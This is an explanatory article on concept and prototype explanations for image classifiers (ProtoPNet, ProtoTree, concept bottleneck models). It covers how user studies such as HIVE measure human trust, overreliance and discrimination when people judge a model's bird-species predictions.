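# Overtrust and miscalibrated reliance caused by concept and prototype explanations

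## What concept and prototype explanations show, and what users are meant to do with them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis. The accurate ones are mostly neural networks, which use many layers of arithmetic, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside why one label came out ahead of another. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reasons, and some offer reasons that people can check against the picture. A concept explanation lists human-named features, such as "striped chest", that the model detected or used. A prototype explanation shows training images, or parts of them, that the model treats as similar to the input. Both are meant to help people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In experiments, however, people who see such explanations often accept wrong predictions,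 which researchers call overreliance.

Suppose a walker who knows little about birds photographs a small brown one, and an app labels it "clay-coloured sparrow" and adds an explanation. She could not have named the bird herself, so she has only the photo and the explanation to help her decide whether to accept the label.

Experimenters have put many people in roughly her position. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to accept or reject a classifier's top label after looking at the photo and an explanation. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) chose bird species partly because non-experts find them hard, so participants have little prior knowledge to use in place of the explanation. Both teams took their bird photos from CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photos of 200 species.

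### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network. It classifies a bird by comparing pieces of the new photo with pieces of training photos.

In training, the network learns ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all for CUB. This requires only species labels, so nobody has to mark the heads and wings. Each prototype starts as a list of numbers with no picture attached. The training procedure then replaces those numbers with the ones that represent the closest patch in any training photo of the same species. This ties the prototype to a piece of a real photo, perhaps the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow.

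When the walker's photo comes in, the network's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, reduce it to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers that stands for one patch of the photo. The network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, and converts distance into similarity:

s = max over all patches of log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A patch very close to the prototype gets a high score, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. Because of the "max", only the best-matching patch counts. Every prototype therefore has a best match in every photo, even one of an unrelated object such as a teapot, and only the size of the score distinguishes a good match from a poor one.

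The score of a species is then a weighted sum over the prototypes:

class score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Training starts with a weight of +1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to depend less on reasoning of the form "it is this bird because it is not that one", so a last training stage pushes most of the negative weights towards zero, leaving almost entirely evidence in favour of the species.

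Chen and colleagues print two real scores for a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its head scores 3.954 against a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. (With a natural logarithm and a negligible ε, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.) Add two invented scores for the wings, set the weight of each species' own prototypes to 1 and all others to 0, and the sums look like this:

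| Species | Head similarity | Wing similarity | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow | 3.954 | 2.1 | 6.054 |
| Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | 1.8 | 3.247 |

Finally, the softmax function turns class scores into probabilities. If these were the only two species, the clay-coloured sparrow would get a probability of about 94 per cent. The prediction is correct, and most of the margin comes from the head.

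*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such models, compares the last layer to a scoring sheet, which fairly describes what the walker receives. Each row pairs a box on her own photo with a patch from a training photo and gives the points for the match. She is meant to judge whether the two patches look alike. The points will help her little, since a newcomer has no way to know whether 3.954 is high. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scores 6.499 and its wing 4.392. The complete sheet for one prediction has ten rows, with source images, heatmaps and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of this and showed their participants mainly the pairs of patches.

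### ProtoTree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged prototypes in a decision tree, which makes the explanation shorter. Each branching point holds one prototype. The model finds the patch of the photo nearest to it and computes their similarity as exp(−d), where d is the distance, so the value lies between 0 and 1. During training, a photo goes down both branches with different weights. For a readable explanation, the model can instead send the photo down only one branch. If the similarity is above 0.5, the part counts as present and the photo goes right; otherwise the part counts as absent and the photo goes left. In their example, the path to "Scarlet Tanager" runs through a red chest (present), a black wing (present) and a black stripe near the eye (absent). A tree for the 200 CUB species keeps about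 200 prototypes and needs around eight decisions per photo. It was also somewhat more accurate than ProtoPNet, at 82.2 per cent against 79.2. The walker now follows a chain of yes-or-no judgements and looks for the one she disagrees with. The absence of a part also counts as evidence, which it hardly does on ProtoPNet's sheet.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives its reasons in words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and applied it to modern networks. The model is a chain of two functions:

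y = f(g(x))

Here x is the photo, g returns a value for each named concept, and f computes the label y from those values. Because f never receives the photo, the concepts act as a bottleneck, and anything that g does not express as a concept cannot affect the label. Koh and colleagues' bird model had 112 concepts, such as wing colours and beak shapes, and their knee x-ray model had ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. Unlike ProtoPNet, a CBM of this type needs training data in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the classes.

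Take a toy version with two concepts, "pale crown stripe" and "streaked nape", each either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Let f compute

score = −1 + 3 × (pale crown stripe) − 2 × (streaked nape)

and return "clay-coloured sparrow" when the score is positive and "Brewer's sparrow" when it is negative. The walker's bird has the stripe and a plain nape. But the stripe is faint in the photo, and g returns 0 for both concepts. The score is −1 and the app answers "Brewer's sparrow", with the crown stripe listed as absent. She looks again, sees the stripe, and switches that concept on. The model recomputes f, the score rises to 2, and the label changes to "clay-coloured sparrow". A change of this kind is an intervention. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate it with a real pair of sparrow species, where switching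 on an undetected "striped chest" corrects the label.

The repair worked because the mistake was in g and the walker read the crown correctly. If she had wrongly switched on "streaked nape" instead, the score would have fallen to −3 and the label would have stayed wrong. If g had got both concepts right but the weights in f were bad, the label could still be wrong even though every listed concept matched the photo, and she would find nothing to correct.

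The concept labels in CUB, the bird dataset, are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they labeled every crow that way. A model trained on these labels may well list features that are typical of the species but don't appear in the photo. A mismatch between the list and the photo is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong label than it seems.

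Concept and prototype explanations have spread beyond photographs, though unevenly. Of the 53 papers on part-prototype models that Elhadri and colleagues reviewed, 42 deal with images and two with text. Bogani and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that sorts emails into legitimate and fraudulent using concepts such as "time pressure". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent example, Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained with a concept layer between the main network and the output. Its library has more than 33,000 concepts, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Steerling-8B has a looser bottleneck than the 2020 CBM, because some information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts.

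### Nearest neighbours and heatmaps

Experimenters often compare these methods with two other kinds of explanation. One is the nearest-neighbour explanation, which shows whole training photos that lie close to the new one. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) gave an early version of the reasoning, which is that a network's internal patterns for a new input should resemble its patterns for training data, so that the training data support the prediction. Experimenters usually measure distance using the features of a trained classifier and take all the neighbours from the species it predicted. The walker might see five photos of clay-coloured sparrows.

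Nearest-neighbour examples can look much like a prototype explanation on screen, but a standard classifier would choose the same label without them, whereas ProtoPNet cannot compute a class score without its prototypes. A pair of patches lets the viewer compare one head or one wing, while a whole photo leaves them to work out which resemblance matters. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may credit the colour when the model used the shape. Patches make this mistake less likely but don't rule it out. Nauta and colleagues admitted that they could not always tell why ProtoTree rated an image as highly similar to a prototype.

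Nearest neighbours can make a mistake very clear to someone who already knows the answer. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 1. The nearest training image was a 1, and anyone who sees the two side by side understands the confusion. The walker doesn't already know the answer, so if the app has the species wrong, five photos of the wrong sparrow may look to her exactly like her bird.

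A heatmap colours the regions of the photo that contributed most to the label. GradCAM, a widely used method, produces one from an already trained network. Chen and colleagues argue that a heatmap only points to the bird's head, while their own method, ProtoPNet, also shows whose head it resembles. A heatmap could show the walker that the model had used the fence instead of the bird, but it could hardly help her tell which of two sparrows she had photographed.

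### What the designers promised

Chen and colleagues wrote that ProtoPNet has "a transparent reasoning process when making predictions". The claim has a basis, because the similarity scores ProtoPNet shows users are the ones that produced the label, whereas most explanation methods construct an explanation for a network that has already been trained. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, argued more broadly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if interpretable models replaced equally accurate black boxes, people would find flaws in models and data that they could not see before. One of her examples is a chest x-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient. Rudin held that the problem would not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model.

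The other designers made similar promises. Nauta and colleagues said that users can easily find the node responsible for a misclassification by tracing the decisions. Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, changes the model's value for that concept, and gets a new grade. Bogani and colleagues describe the common assumption that inspecting and changing concepts should help users notice when the model has detected one wrongly, and so rely on the model appropriately.

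These promises mix a claim about models with a claim about people. The first is that the explanation reports the model's actual calculation. The architecture largely guarantees this, although Elhadri and colleagues describe cases where the highlighted region differs from the region the model relied on. The second is that a person who reads the explanation will notice a mistake, which no architecture can guarantee. The best early evidence for this second claim concerns experts looking for flaws in a whole model. Nauta and colleagues read through one of their trees and found that it used the presence of a green leaf to distinguish a gray catbird from a black tern. They had the entire tree in front of them and knew that leaves are no part of a catbird, whereas the walker has one photo and does not know the right answer.

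The designers of these methods first supported them with worked examples and automated tests. Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy against comparable ordinary networks, and showed how it classified sample birds. Nauta and colleagues measured accuracy and counted prototypes, reasonably assuming that a smaller tree is easier to read. Koh and colleagues came closest to testing use by simulating interventions. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3. But the corrections came from a program that looked up the true values, so the test left out mistakes a radiologist might make, such as misreading an x-ray or leaving a wrong value uncorrected. Koh and colleagues said that more careful human studies were needed to show that a radiologist working with the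 model outperforms either one alone.

Kim and colleagues complained that researchers often argue for interpretability from a few exemplary explanations. They then ran what they describe as the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in which participants found more than half of the wrong predictions convincing. Large user trials of CBMs came later, and Bogani and colleagues still described the evidence as limited in September 2026. Work on prototypes is still mostly about building models. Of the 53 papers surveyed by Elhadri and colleagues, 45 propose or apply methods and three analyse existing ones. Tests with domain experts on real tasks are still rare because they are so expensive.

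## Trust, reliance, discrimination and confidence: definitions and measures

Suppose a trial of the walker's bird app compares people who see explanations with people who see only labels. The explanation group might report more trust in the app, accept more of its labels, identify more birds correctly, or feel more confident in their answers. Any of these can happen without the others, and only some would suggest that explanations help people catch mistakes.

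### Trust and reliance

A widely used definition, which Lee and See proposed for automation in 2004, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether she follows the prediction. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A person may also trust an adviser in general and still reject one piece of advice.

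Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire ("I think I can trust the AI", from 1 to 7) and reliance by counting how often people follow the AI's advice. The two measures are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

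Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. If the app is right 80 per cent of the time and the walker believes it is right 95 per cent of the time, she overtrusts it, even if she rejects every label that day. A trust score of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire can't show overtrust by itself, because nobody knows what level of reliability a 5 stands for. Overreliance, which is following a wrong prediction, doesn't require overtrust. She may think the app is mediocre but follow it because she has nothing better to go on.

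Some researchers use "overreliance" to describe a person's overall behavior. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, apply it to someone who accepts more predictions than the model gets right. By that definition, a user who accepts seven of ten labels from a model that is right on seven does not overrely, even if she accepts all three wrong labels and rejects three correct ones, leaving her with four right answers. Applying the term to each wrong prediction a person accepts is more useful for judging an explanation.

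### Warranted and unwarranted trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe people as trusting a model to keep a particular "contract", such as naming birds correctly. The model is trustworthy if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and otherwise unwarranted, even if it happens to match the model's ability.

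Their example is a polished interface. Teams with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often trust a good one. But if the team made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, her trust would stay the same, so it is unwarranted even if the model always works well for her.

Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the model's real ability, and measuring it again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A prototype explanation could easily fail this test. ProtoPNet always finds some best match, so even a worse model would show the walker neat pairs of patches. If the pairs are why she trusts the model, she will trust the worse one just as much.

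Jacovi and colleagues also argue that a lay person who does not know what good reasoning about a task looks like cannot gain warranted trust from a model's reasoning, however simple it is, though she might gain it from the model's track record. They add that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. This is a problem for experiments in which paid participants label birds and lose little by a wrong answer.

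### Discrimination and acceptance bias

In a typical test, a user sees a prediction and accepts or rejects it. Let H be the share of correct predictions the user accepts, and let F be the share of wrong predictions the user accepts, also called the false acceptance rate. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a user can get a perfect H of 1 by accepting everything or a perfect F of 0 by rejecting everything.

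Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes between a user's ability to recognise mistakes and her general readiness to accept predictions. Each prediction, together with its explanation, strikes her as more or less convincing, and she accepts those above some threshold. Correct predictions are more convincing on average. The basic version of the theory assumes that convincingness follows a bell curve for correct predictions and another of equal width for incorrect ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

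Nobody can observe the curves, but H and F reveal them through a function called z. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then z(p) is the point on it that has a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means the user cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones. A negative c means she leans towards accepting predictions, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

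The difference between H and F changes when only the threshold moves, so it does not measure discrimination alone. A user with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 accepts 69 per cent of correct predictions and 31 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. If she becomes more lenient and c drops to −1, she accepts 93 and 69 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 24 points, although she is as good at spotting mistakes as before.

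If she accepts every correct prediction, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this remedy.

A shift in c can hide behind steady accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Compared with people who worked alone, those who saw an AI recommendation had a c that was lower by 0.19, and by 0.34 if an explanation came with it. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly. (A "hit" in this experiment was spotting a theme that was really there, so c measured people's readiness to see a theme, not their readiness to accept the AI's word.)

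### What the user would have answered alone

H and F leave out what the user thought before she saw the prediction. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. This allows two rates of appropriate reliance:

relative AI reliance = times she switched to correct advice / times her first answer was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times she kept her correct answer / times her first answer was correct and the advice was wrong

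Ideally both are 100 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because if she then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself.

A study that records only the final answer cannot show whether a wrong label led the walker to abandon the right species or merely matched a mistake she had already made. Schemmer and colleagues consider that difference ethically important. It also matters for determining whether an explanation misled people.

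They tested the two rates in an experiment where 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without highlights and 39 per cent with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without highlights and 69 per cent with them, which could be due to chance. Average trust was also similar, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so people's behaviour may have changed without a change in their attitude.

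Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because a person who never changes her mind scores 100 per cent. Without highlights, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong. (These figures come from different reviews, so the comparison is rough.)

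People are often reluctant to change their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their first answer in 34 per cent of cases, and kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice in 80 per cent. Asking for an answer before showing the advice may contribute to this reluctance, since Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a first answer can anchor the second. They also point out that many real decisions involve no independent first answer.

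The walker has no useful first answer to record. If she had to pick from 200 species, she would nearly always be wrong, so her relative self-reliance would depend on a few lucky guesses. H and F are more practical measures for someone like her.

### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence is a person's belief that her own decision is right, whereas trust concerns the system. She is well calibrated if her confidence matches her results, so that 80 per cent of the answers she gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Researchers can check this only if participants report their confidence as a percentage. Many studies use a five-point or seven-point scale instead, which can show that confidence rose but not that it is now too high.

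In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) measured agreement and confidence separately while people checked a question-answering model. Relevant background information cut agreement with wrong answers from 61 to 47 per cent and left agreement with correct ones unchanged. On a five-point scale, confidence rose from 4.05 to 4.49 when people judged accurately and from 3.55 to 3.89 when they judged inaccurately, although neither rise met the study's corrected threshold for significance. People caught more of the model's mistakes, but they may also have become more confident about the ones they missed.

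### Three groups compared

In a hypothetical trial for comparing the measures, users decide which of two sparrow species appears in each of 100 photos, and the model is right on 80 of them. A comparison group sees only the model's labels, and three other groups each also see a different explanation. Without the model, every group would get 60 per cent right, both on the 80 photos the model gets right and on the 20 it gets wrong. Users keep their first answer when the model agrees with it.

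| Measure | Labels only | Accepts more | Discriminates better | Only more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (H) | 64 of 80 (0.80) | 72 of 80 (0.90) | 66 of 80 (0.825) | 64 of 80 (0.80) |
| Wrong predictions accepted (F) | 13 of 20 (0.65) | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 13 of 20 (0.65) |
| Final accuracy | 71% | 76% | 76% | 71% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
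| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.61 | −1.06 | −0.47 | −0.61 |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 32 (50%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | 18 of 32 (56%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 12 (58%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Average confidence | 71% | 76% | 76% | 85% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 points |

For the labels-only group, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.65) is 0.385, so d′ is 0.842 − 0.385 = 0.46 and c is −(0.842 + 0.385)/2 = −0.61.

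Two of the explanations raise accuracy by the same five points. With one, users accept eight more correct labels and three more wrong ones, and their accuracy rises only because the model is usually right. Their d′ is almost unchanged, and they reject wrong labels less often. With the other, users discriminate better. They accept about as many labels as the comparison group (76 compared with 77), but more of those labels are correct, and both of their reliance rates rise.

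Schoeffer and colleagues proved that even when people cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones at all, their expected accuracy rises steadily with the share they accept, as long as the model is right more than half the time. With a model that is 80 per cent accurate, each increase of ten percentage points in acceptance raises expected accuracy by six points. All four groups in the example would have done better by accepting every label, which would have given them 80 per cent accuracy.

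In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

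The last group in the table gives the same answers as the comparison group but is more confident in them. Suppose its users state 95 per cent confidence on 50 photos and get 38 (76 per cent) right, and state 75 per cent confidence on the other 50 and get 33 (66 per cent) right. They are overconfident at both levels, because their accuracy is lower than their stated confidence.

In the example, the labels-only group accepted 13 wrong labels, but their first answers show that users had already made the same mistake in eight of these cases. They changed a correct answer to match the model's wrong label in only five.

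### How researchers use the terms now

Researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Ten compared only the final decision with the advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two assessed whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. Accuracy was the most common measure, in 16 studies, followed by overreliance in 13. Relative AI reliance appeared in ten and relative self-reliance in nine. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, but Raees and Papangelis rightly say that this cannot show whether the reliance was appropriate. Their list of measures does not include d′ or c.

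"Overreliance" can refer to different calculations. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that counts every time a person accepts wrong advice. The formula in their appendix counts only the times a person gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, as a share of all initial disagreements with the AI. For the labels-only group above, the first method gives 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent, and the second gives 5 out of 44, or 11 per cent.

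### Two hard cases

Suppose the app has been right on 95 of the walker's last 100 birds. The patches it shows her look alike, and she accepts the label, which turns out to be wrong. She has overrelied, but it is hard to see what she should have done differently.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this way of judging her "outcome-graded" and object to it. Nobody can apply it until the result is known, and it can lead to opposite verdicts on identical cases, as when two loan applicants have the same file and the same favourable prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI wherever it can be expected to outperform her. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the model 99.999 per cent, and she is unsure of the answer, she should follow the model, even on the rare occasion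 when it is wrong.

This is fairer to the walker, but someone then has to decide what she should have expected, and whether to base that on the app's record, the type of photo, or the explanation itself. Grading by outcome requires only the correct label. Luck can decide a single case, so one accepted mistake is poor evidence against a user. Luck matters much less over many predictions, especially when two groups see the same ones, so a higher F among people who see explanations than among people who don't is good evidence against the explanations.

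Now suppose she accepts every label from a model that is 95 per cent accurate. She gets 95 birds out of 100 right, far more than she could alone. H and F are both 1, so she shows no discrimination. But the usual correction for extreme values makes it look as if she does. With 95 correct predictions and five wrong, it changes H to 95.5/96 and F to 5.5/6, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The experimenter can avoid this by showing equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, as Schemmer and colleagues did.

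Researchers disagree about whether her reliance is appropriate. By Fok and Weld's standard it is, provided she cannot recognise the five mistakes. Raees and Papangelis would call it mere compliance. Schemmer and colleagues require the person and the model together to outperform either alone, but someone who accepts everything can only equal the model. Accepting everything is her best policy if the mistakes follow no pattern that she could detect, but if the app tends to fail on photos with a faint crown stripe, she could learn to look out for those and do better.

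She doesn't overtrust the app if she believes it is right 95 per cent of the time. Her trust may still be unwarranted. If an update cut the app's accuracy to 70 per cent and she trusted it as much as before, her trust was never based on its ability. She could also follow the same policy without looking at the explanations.

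## Accepting wrong predictions: HIVE and the studies that repeated its tasks

Kim and colleagues designed HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to test whether people can use an explanation to tell a right prediction from a wrong one. Its main task puts each participant in nearly the same position as the walker.

### How HIVE works

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Eleven used bird photos from CUB, and eight used ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes everyday objects. Five of the bird studies tested prototype explanations, two from ProtoPNet and three from ProtoTree. The others tested heatmaps from either GradCAM or BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of a photo, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used.

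The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. A ProtoPNet session took about 14 minutes and a ProtoTree session about 10. Each study had ten sets of photos, and five people worked through each set.

In the agreement task, each participant judged ten predictions, five right and five wrong, in random order. Participants saw one explanation per photo and rated the prediction on a four-point scale, from confident it was incorrect to confident it was correct. Kim and colleagues counted the top two ratings as acceptance. In the distinction task, participants saw four explanations for the same photo, each for a different class, and picked the class they thought was correct.

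In the prototype studies, Kim and colleagues replaced the species names with numbers such as "Species 90", so that participants could not reject "cardinal" merely because the bird was brown.

They also simplified the displays. They removed the heatmaps, similarity scores, weights and class totals from ProtoPNet's display, leaving pairs of patches and the training photos that the prototypes came from. The ProtoTree they tested had 511 nodes, so participants saw only the path each photo took through it. In most of the prototype studies, participants also rated how similar the two patches in each pair looked, which made it hard to answer without looking at the patches.

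Before the tasks, all participants read a plain description of the method and saw one explanation of a correct prediction and one of a wrong prediction. Participants in the ProtoTree studies also practised on a small tree that sorted fruit by colour, count and shape. They got 86.5 per cent of the practice questions right, so difficulty with decision trees can't explain much of their later results.

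### Judging one prediction at a time

The table gives the results of the agreement task for birds. Two rows come from extra studies in which people saw three example photos of the predicted species next to the heatmap.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
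| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| GradCAM heatmap and example photos | 83.2% | 63.2% | 0.62 | −0.65 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| BagNet heatmap and example photos | 83.6% | 55.6% | 0.84 | −0.56 |

Kim and colleagues reported the acceptance rates but not d′ or c. The d′ and c columns are illustrations, calculated from the average rates with the formulas given earlier. For ProtoPNet, z(0.732) is 0.619 and z(0.536) is 0.090, so d′ is 0.619 − 0.090 = 0.53 and c is −(0.619 + 0.090)/2 = −0.35.

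People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. With ProtoTree, they were almost as likely to accept a wrong species as a right one. Kim and colleagues ran two versions of the ProtoTree test. One asked people to rate similarity, and the other asked them to identify the first step in the decision path that they disagreed with. Accuracy stayed below 54 per cent in both versions, and the researchers could not conclude that people did better than guessing in either.

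ProtoPNet did better. Its 53.6 per cent is close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance. Its correct predictions had an average rating of 3.0 and its wrong ones 2.4, just below the neutral point of 2.5, so its mistakes left people more undecided than convinced. ProtoTree's wrong predictions averaged 2.7, on the believing side of neutral, and its correct ones only 2.8.

Kim and colleagues describe the general lean towards acceptance as confirmation bias, and c is negative in every row. But the lean could also come from a reasonable expectation that the model would usually be right. People generally expect software to work, and the ProtoPNet they tested classifies 79.9 per cent of CUB's test photos correctly. Someone who expected it to be right on eight photos out of ten would sensibly accept most of its predictions, although it was right on only five out of ten in the study.

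The lean towards accepting predictions also had little effect on overall accuracy. A ProtoPNet user with the same d′ and a c of 0 would accept about 40 per cent of wrong predictions instead of 54, but she would also reject 40 per cent of correct ones instead of 27, so her accuracy would stay at about 60 per cent. Being more sceptical doesn't fix her main problem, which is that she can barely tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

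The walker needs to know how far she can trust a label she has accepted after inspecting its explanation. If the experiment's rates carried over to ordinary use, 79.9 per cent of all ProtoPNet's labels would be right, compared with 84.4 per cent of those she accepted. For ProtoTree, the figure would rise from 81.7 to 82.4 per cent. These are small gains for ten minutes of comparing patches, and to get them she would also have to reject between a quarter and a third of the correct labels.

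These values of d′ probably understate what individuals can do. If two people each have a d′ of 1, but one is very lenient (c = −1) and the other very strict (c = 1), their average acceptance rates are 62 per cent for correct predictions and 38 per cent for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. HIVE's participants do seem to have differed a lot. The share of wrong ProtoPNet predictions that each person accepted had a standard deviation of 36 points, when chance alone would produce about 22 over five photos. Some of the extra spread may come from the photo sets, since some were surely harder than others. Even so, nothing here suggests that ProtoPNet users were good at catching mistakes.

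Compared with the prototype methods, a GradCAM heatmap alone was nearly useless for spotting errors. This is unsurprising, because the heatmap usually highlights the bird whether the prediction is right or wrong. According to the *Supplementary material for “HIVE”*, the hottest point lay on the bird in 92 per cent of GradCAM's heatmaps for correct predictions and in 83 per cent of those for wrong ones.

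Adding three photos of the predicted species raised d′ from 0.15 to 0.62 for GradCAM and from 0.50 to 0.84 for BagNet. With the photos, both methods had a higher d′ than ProtoPNet. Each method came with its own classifier, which made its own mistakes, so these results don't establish that three ordinary photos work better than ten matched patches. But ProtoPNet's pairs show no clear advantage over the simpler display.

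With example photos, people accepted 8 to 11 percentage points more of the correct predictions, but only 2 to 4 points fewer of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, GradCAM users with example photos accepted slightly more wrong predictions than those without (56.4 against 55.2 per cent). Kim and colleagues suggest that when an accurate classifier is wrong, its top answer is often convincing.

### Choosing among four species

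In the distinction task, people picked the correct species 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet explanations and 33.8 per cent of the time with ProtoTree explanations. Both results were reliably better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

These figures are weaker evidence that people can catch mistakes than they seem. For the two prototype methods, Kim and colleagues used only photos that the model had classified correctly, so the correct answer was always the species that the model had ranked first. A participant who simply reproduced the model's judgement would have scored 100 per cent without showing any ability to notice an error. Kim and colleagues restricted the photos to keep the task manageable, since each photo came with four full ProtoPNet explanations and many patches to compare. Even so, each person got through only four photos.

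The ProtoPNet result does show that people preferred the explanation for a wrong species almost half the time, even though the model gave the right species the highest score. Participants had a reason to try, because their bonus depended on beating chance.

In the ProtoTree version, participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes, then made those two themselves, judging each time whether the part in the prototype was present in the photo. Two yes-or-no decisions lead to four possible species. If both decisions were equally hard and independent, a score of 33.8 per cent would mean that participants got each one right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

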